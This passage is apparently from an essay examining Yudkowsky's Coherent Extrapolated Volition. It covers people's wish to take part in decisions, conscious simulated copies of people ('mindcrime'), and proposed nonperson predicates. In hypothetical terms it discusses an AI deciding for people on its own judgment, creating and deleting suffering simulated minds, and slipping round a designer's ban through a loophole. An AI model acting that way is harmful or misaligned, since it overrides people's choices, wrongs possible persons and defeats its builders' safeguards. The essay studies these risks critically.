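Yudkowsky writes that knowing his personal choices had played a role in the extrapolation would give him "a sense of meaning and participation", though he guesses that CEV can work without it. The role he describes is closer to being noticed than to taking part, since an AI that modelled him closely could take account of every detail while he slept.

People may value taking a more active part. Fred might enjoy arguing about the reef, get better at judging such questions, and become someone whose advice his neighbours want. He might prefer a good decision that the islanders made themselves to a slightly better one made for them.

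A perfect CEV would include this fact about him. Suppose that closing the reef immediately is worth 10 to the islanders. If they spend a season arguing first, the closure is worth only 8 because fewer fish survive, but making the decision themselves is worth another 3. That totals 11, so the AI should leave the decision to them. Yudkowsky guesses that people would generally want something like this, with CEV giving civilisation emergency first aid but not deciding their futures for them.

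So if participation is good for people, the AI can provide it once it is running. But by then it is too late for Fred to help decide whether to build it. If he would have valued a part in that decision, the designers have to offer it before they can use CEV to find out what he values.

Fred also doesn't have the last say if the AI lets him participate because he would benefit. Enoch's daughter might pass the salt because she has worked out that her father will be happier seasoning his own food, but she could withhold it tomorrow if she concluded otherwise.

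### When the model is someone

A perfect model of a person may itself be a person. In his 2008 post *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky warned that an AI trying to predict people as accurately as possible might create new people in its calculations. He compared this with astronomy, where accurate prediction came to mean calculating each planet's position moment by moment. A similarly detailed model of a person would have to predict the person's answer when asked whether they are conscious, and it might output "yes" for much the same reasons that the person says it.

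Nobody has a reliable test for whether such a model has experiences. Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* proposes three necessary conditions for being a person: agency, self-awareness, and theory of mind, the ability to understand what others think. Ward finds the evidence on whether present language models meet them "surprisingly inconclusive". A perfect model of Fred would act as if it met all three, but even meeting them would not prove that the model was a person with experiences, because the conditions are necessary and not sufficient.

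If the model is conscious, a copy of Fred takes part in the extrapolation, but the living Fred does not, and he remembers nothing of the fifty simulated years. The copy's consent is not Fred's, just as a twin brother's would not be. The copy starts out with Fred's character and memories, but the idealising step is meant to change him, so he becomes less like Fred with every simulated year.

The AI may also wrong the copy. To find out what Fred would think after losing a child, it might make the copy live through the loss and then switch the copy off. Yudkowsky worries especially about the models an AI tries and rejects. If it tests trillions of detailed hypotheses about people, it might create trillions of people and let each one die when it rules out that hypothesis. The Alignment Forum's *Mindcrime*, which uses that word for moral harm inside a computation, points out that an AI could do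 all this without hurting anyone outside the computation.

Including the copies in CEV would be difficult. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that some digital minds might have claims to moral or political status, but that human norms won't always suit them. For example, if the AI needed one conscious copy to model a typical person and a thousand to model Fred, giving each copy an equal vote would give Fred's copies a thousand times the influence. If the copies had no vote, they would be people whose lives the AI used for somebody else's benefit. A copy of Fred who knew that the AI was about to delete him would probably want to go on living, and the AI would have to avoid recording this as the living Fred's wish.

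The AI's builders could try to forbid conscious models. Yudkowsky proposes a *nonperson predicate*, a test that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. If it returns 0, the model is definitely not a person and is safe to run in this respect. If it returns 1, the AI must not run the model, although it might be harmless. He admits that he has no useful version of such a test. A model of a planet should pass easily, but CEV depends on models of people, which are the hardest to clear.

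The ban could also push the AI towards models that get round it. LessWrong's *Mindcrime* warns that when a test blocks the best ways of modelling humans, the next best is unusually likely to exploit a loophole and create a person in a way nobody foresaw. It suggests that some AIs could avoid modelling humans in detail. That may suit an AI with a limited task, but CEV would have to rely on rough models of the population.

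A ban might bias the results as well as make predictions about individuals less accurate. Yudkowsky calls such bias a worrying possibility in Question 5 of his 2004 essay. Suppose that 70% of people favour X, but that 30% of all people would turn against it after a bereavement that the AI can't simulate without creating someone who grieves. Full extrapolation would put support at 40%. If the AI leaves out the bereavement, it will put support at 70%, however many people it models. A more careful AI would report a range from 40% to 70%, but then it couldn't say whether a majority would support X.

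A ban might also prevent the AI from predicting what people would decide about the ban itself. Yudkowsky's example is the question of what counts as a sentient simulation. The AI needs a rule before it simulates anyone in detail, but it may need detailed simulations to learn which rule people would want on reflection. So the programmers, or whoever they consult, would have to choose the first rule.

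Living people can supply some of what the ban leaves out. Many have lost someone, and the AI can ask how the loss changed their minds without making anyone new go through it. But they can't describe experiences that no one has had yet, so the AI would have to guess at those, create someone to have them, or wait until people had lived through them.
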